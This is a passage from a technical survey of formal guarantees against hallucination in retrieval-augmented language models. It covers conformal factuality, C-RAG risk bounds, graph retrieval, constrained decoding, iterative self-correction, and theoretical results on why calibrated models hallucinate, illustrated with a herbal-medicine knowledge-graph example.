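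GPT-6 Luna wrote the answers and also decided which claims had support, so the guarantee depends on how accurate its judgement was. The confidence scores were also crude, because they measured how similar a claim was to a retrieved passage. A claim that a weld's heat input is 800 joules per millimetre would look almost identical to a passage that gives 640. Crude scores don't invalidate the limit, but they help explain why the filter had to delete so much.

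The limit can fail when the answers being checked differ from the calibration data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers could then fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. It also fell sharply when the team replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

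Those tests assumed perfect retrieval by giving every model enough reference material to answer the question. A real system would also make retrieval errors, but calibration can account for them if the calibration answers come from the complete system. Chen and colleagues also found a cheaper way to score claims. On biographies, a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did at least as well as much larger language models.

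### Bounding the average risk

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) calculates an upper limit on a retrieval system's average risk without changing its answers. Risk can be any score from 0 to 1 where higher is worse, such as 1 for an answer with a false statement and 0 for one without. To get this limit, the method measures the average risk on calibration questions and adds a margin for chance.

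Suppose 5 of 100 calibration answers contain a false statement. C-RAG's formula then gives an upper limit of about 10.7% for the true rate, with 90% confidence. If 50 of 1,000 answers do, the limit falls to about 6.4%. The method can also identify which settings, such as the number of retrieved examples, keep the risk below a chosen level.

The published experiments don't limit false statements, however, because they measure risk as one minus ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score. If the reference is "The pill is not safe in pregnancy", the answer "The pill is safe in pregnancy" has a risk of only about 0.08. A team could use the same formula with a better measure of risk.

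Kang and colleagues also prove that retrieval is likely to lower the limit. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove something similar, but Kang and colleagues' theorem applies to a transformer with a single attention layer that treats each example as one token. It assumes that the retrieved items are worked examples from a large collection, and that both the retriever and the model do better than chance. It doesn't cover fine-tuning.

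Another of their theorems allows the questions to change after calibration. It measures the change by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If pregnancy questions rise from 10% to 32% of the total and nothing else changes, the distance is about 0.2. At that distance, if the error rate in calibration was 5%, the theorem guarantees only that the new error rate is at most about 24%, even with unlimited calibration data.

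### Retrieving the right part of the graph

Zhou, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Aware Flow Diffusion for Graph-Based RAG with Retrieval Guarantees*, prove a result about retrieval itself. Their method starts from entities that match the question and spreads a quantity called mass through the graph. Each entity can hold a limited amount, usually equal to its number of edges, and passes any excess to its neighbours. More of the excess flows along edges whose two ends resemble each other and the question. The system retrieves the entities that fill up and pass mass on.

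Let $T_u$ be the capacity of entity $u$. If the team injects $1 + \beta$ times the total capacity of the relevant entities, then with high probability the system retrieves all of them, and

$$\sum_{\text{irrelevant, retrieved}} T_u \le \beta \sum_{\text{relevant}} T_u$$

This $\beta$ is unrelated to the constant in DPO. For example, if the relevant entities can hold 40 units and $\beta$ is 0.1, the team injects 44 units. The relevant entities fill up, leaving at most 4 units for irrelevant ones.

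This works only if almost no mass leaks out before the relevant entities are full, so the theorem needs strong assumptions. The relevant entities must be connected to one another. Their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) must match the question's embedding apart from random noise, and those of irrelevant entities must be far from it. Relative to the noise, this distance must grow faster than $\sqrt{d \log N}$, where $d$ is the length of the embeddings and $N$ the number of entities. For 10,000 entities and the 1,536-number embeddings used in the experiments, this expression is about 119.

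A herbal graph would probably violate these assumptions, because a relevant contraindication can be far from a question that doesn't mention it, and the two halloysite decoctions probably have similar embeddings. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings may work poorly in specialist fields and handle negation badly. The team also has to know the total capacity of the relevant entities before finding them.

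Even perfect retrieval wouldn't guarantee a correct answer, because the graph may be wrong or incomplete and the model may misuse what it receives. In the experiments, the system's answers matched the reference exactly on 58% of HotpotQA questions and 34% of MuSiQue questions. Even allowing for correct answers that exact matching rejects and questions where retrieval may have failed, these results are far from a guarantee of accuracy.

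### Allowing only paths that exist

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that controls what the model can write. The system collects all knowledge-graph paths of up to a chosen length that start from the entities in the question. It stores them as a prefix tree, which shows which tokens can come next after any partial path. While the model writes its reasoning path, the system sets the probability of every token the tree doesn't allow to zero.

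Suppose the model has written "Intestinal Wind Bleeding Pill CONTRAINDICATED IN", and the graph has only two such relations for the pill, to pregnancy and to yin deficiency with fire. The model can then continue only with one of those two. This guarantee holds whatever the model's parameters are, so SFT and DPO can't weaken it.

Luo and colleagues describe the result as zero hallucination, but by this they mean that the graph fully supports the reasoning paths. Once the path is complete, the model writes its answer without restrictions. A second, more powerful model then reads several paths with their proposed answers and writes the final answer, also without restrictions.

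An example from Luo and colleagues shows how a valid path can lead to a wrong conclusion. The graph states that Alice is married to Bob and that Bob is the father of Charlie. They infer that Alice could be Charlie's mother, but she could also be his stepmother. Similarly, a path from a pill to one of its herbs and then to a complaint that herb treats doesn't show that the pill treats the complaint. If the graph lacks a contraindication, the model can't cite it in a path, but it can still conclude that the pill is safe.

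Training can make this problem worse. Luo and colleagues train a small model to write the shortest path between the entities in a question and its answer, but that path may not be the reason the answer is correct. A safer system would let the model state only conclusions that follow from a rule approved by experts, such as "if a formula is contraindicated in a condition the patient has, don't recommend it".

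The method also requires extra computation, because the number of paths grows quickly with their length. If every entity has 20 outgoing relations, a single starting point has 8,000 three-step paths. The team also needs a model whose token probabilities it can change during generation, which many commercial services don't allow.

### Repeated correction

A system can also check its answer against a graph and correct the riskiest claims, repeating the process if necessary. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, TIGER, for models that describe images, sound and video. TIGER extracts one graph of facts from the input and another from the answer. A claim is high-risk if nothing in the input graph supports it or something there contradicts it. The model then rewrites the riskiest claims.

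TIGER extracts the two graphs separately because a model that is shown its own mistake while checking the input may repeat it. In one example, a photograph showed a wakeboarder but no boat. The model's free description attached the tow rope to a boat, but its list of separate facts described the rope's source as out of sight.

Let $R_t$ be the total risk after $t$ rounds, $a$ the share of claims that the model rewrites in each round, and $g$ the share of their risk that rewriting removes. Each round may also add up to $b$ units of risk through side effects and $\ell$ through errors in extracting the facts. Zhao and colleagues prove that

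$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le (1 - ag)^T R_0 + \frac{b + \ell}{ag}$$

after $T$ rounds. The riskiest share $a$ of the claims carries at least a share $a$ of the total risk, so each round removes at least a share $ag$ and adds at most $b + \ell$. Repeating this calculation gives the formula.

For example, suppose the initial risk is 10, $a$ is 0.4, $g$ is 0.5 and $b + \ell$ is 0.3. The upper limit on the risk is about 4.8 after five rounds and 2.6 after ten, and it never falls below 1.5. If $b + \ell$ were 2 instead, the last term alone would be 10, and the formula would not guarantee any improvement.

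A sceptic would mainly doubt the proof's assumption that rewriting removes a fixed share of the risk on average. A team has to measure $g$, $b$ and $\ell$ on its own answers before it can use the formula. Risk here is measured against the input, so if a graph summary is wrong, repeated correction could introduce its mistake into a correct answer.

### Why some models must hallucinate

Other proofs seem to rule out any such guarantees. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which a model can't work out from other facts. They assume error-free training documents and a model that writes without a prompt. With 99% probability, under a further condition that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others,

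$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge m - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents, $n$. $F$ is the number of true facts, and $H$ is the number of similar statements that are false. Miscalibration measures the gap between the probabilities the model gives to statements and how often such statements occur in real text. With a million documents, an $m$ of 20%, a million false statements for every true one and perfect calibration, the hallucination rate is at least 19.3%.

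The argument relies on a statistical rule from the 1950s that the share of facts seen only once is a good estimate of how often the next document will contain a new fact. A calibrated model has to assign roughly that much total probability to unseen statements. Nearly all of these statements are false, and the model can't distinguish the few that are true.

Many specialist facts appear only once or twice in any collection, so the result is relevant to models that answer from memory, such as the fine-tuned river model. But Kalai and Vempala stress that it doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Further training can reduce hallucination while worsening calibration, and they consider consulting a database of facts a justified remedy. They find no statistical reason why unfaithful statements must occur when the source text is available, because a system could check each statement and remove the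 unsupported ones. Their definition of truth is also narrow, since a "fact" in this framework is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce (*Innovation*, 2026).

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". It points out that a program with a database of questions and answers could avoid hallucination entirely by answering only those questions and declining the rest. It argues that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which are trained only to imitate text.

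"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucination after further training largely to tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests it examines give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that is 30% sure of an answer has an expected score of 0.3 points if it guesses and zero if it abstains. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search fails.

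Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. If the model's confidence is 80%, the expected score from answering is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ point, so it should abstain. At 95%, the expected score is 0.5 points, so it should answer.

The same principle applies to SFT and DPO. SFT examples whose summaries lack the answer can train the model to abstain. In DPO, abstention can be the preferred answer for such a summary, as long as the scorer doesn't give it the lowest mark.

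### Recalibrating after each change

A threshold such as 0.78 applies to only one version of a system. Suppose a claim's score is the share of five extra answers that repeat it, and a false claim about pregnancy appears in two of them. If DPO makes the model's answers more uniform, the claim may appear in all five, raising its score from 0.4 to 1. It would then pass the old threshold, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes overall. SFT can also lower the scores of true claims, causing the old threshold to delete too many of them.

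Changes to the graph have similar effects. A new relation can alter which facts the system retrieves, what the summary contains and how the claims score. If the team used the graph to decide which claims were true, correcting a relation changes those labels too. C-RAG allows for changed questions but assumes that the system stays the same, so it doesn't solve this problem.

After each round of SFT or DPO, or each change to the graph, the team should therefore freeze the whole system, generate new answers to the calibration questions, label the claims and calculate a new threshold. It can reuse the old questions if they still resemble what users ask and played no part in training or in choosing between versions. Questions from the training data would make the system look more accurate than it is, and the threshold would be too low. With 99 questions and ten claims per answer, each recalibration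 takes 990 checks, so it makes sense to group small changes to the graph into occasional releases.

Graph-constrained reasoning needs no calibration, but the team has to rebuild the prefix tree when the graph changes. For the repeated correction formula, the team has to remeasure $g$, $b$ and $\ell$ if the model that rewrites the claims changes.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Error left open |
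|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal factuality | On average, no more than a chosen share of answers keep a false claim | Calibration questions resemble new ones, the system is unchanged and the labels are right | Deleted warnings, empty answers, errors concentrated in one type of question |
| C-RAG | Average risk stays below a calculated limit, with a chosen confidence | The questions change by no more than a stated distance | Individual bad answers and anything the risk measure misses |
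| Query-aware flow diffusion | The system retrieves all relevant entities and few others, with high probability | Relevant entities are connected, resemble the question and differ clearly from the rest | False or missing facts in the graph, and misuse of correct ones |
| Graph-constrained reasoning | Every reasoning path exists in the graph | The prefix tree matches the current graph | False relations, irrelevant paths and wrong conclusions |
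| Repeated correction | Expected risk falls towards a fixed level | Each round removes a fixed share of the risk in the claims it rewrites and adds only a limited amount | The remaining risk, and claims that match a false source |
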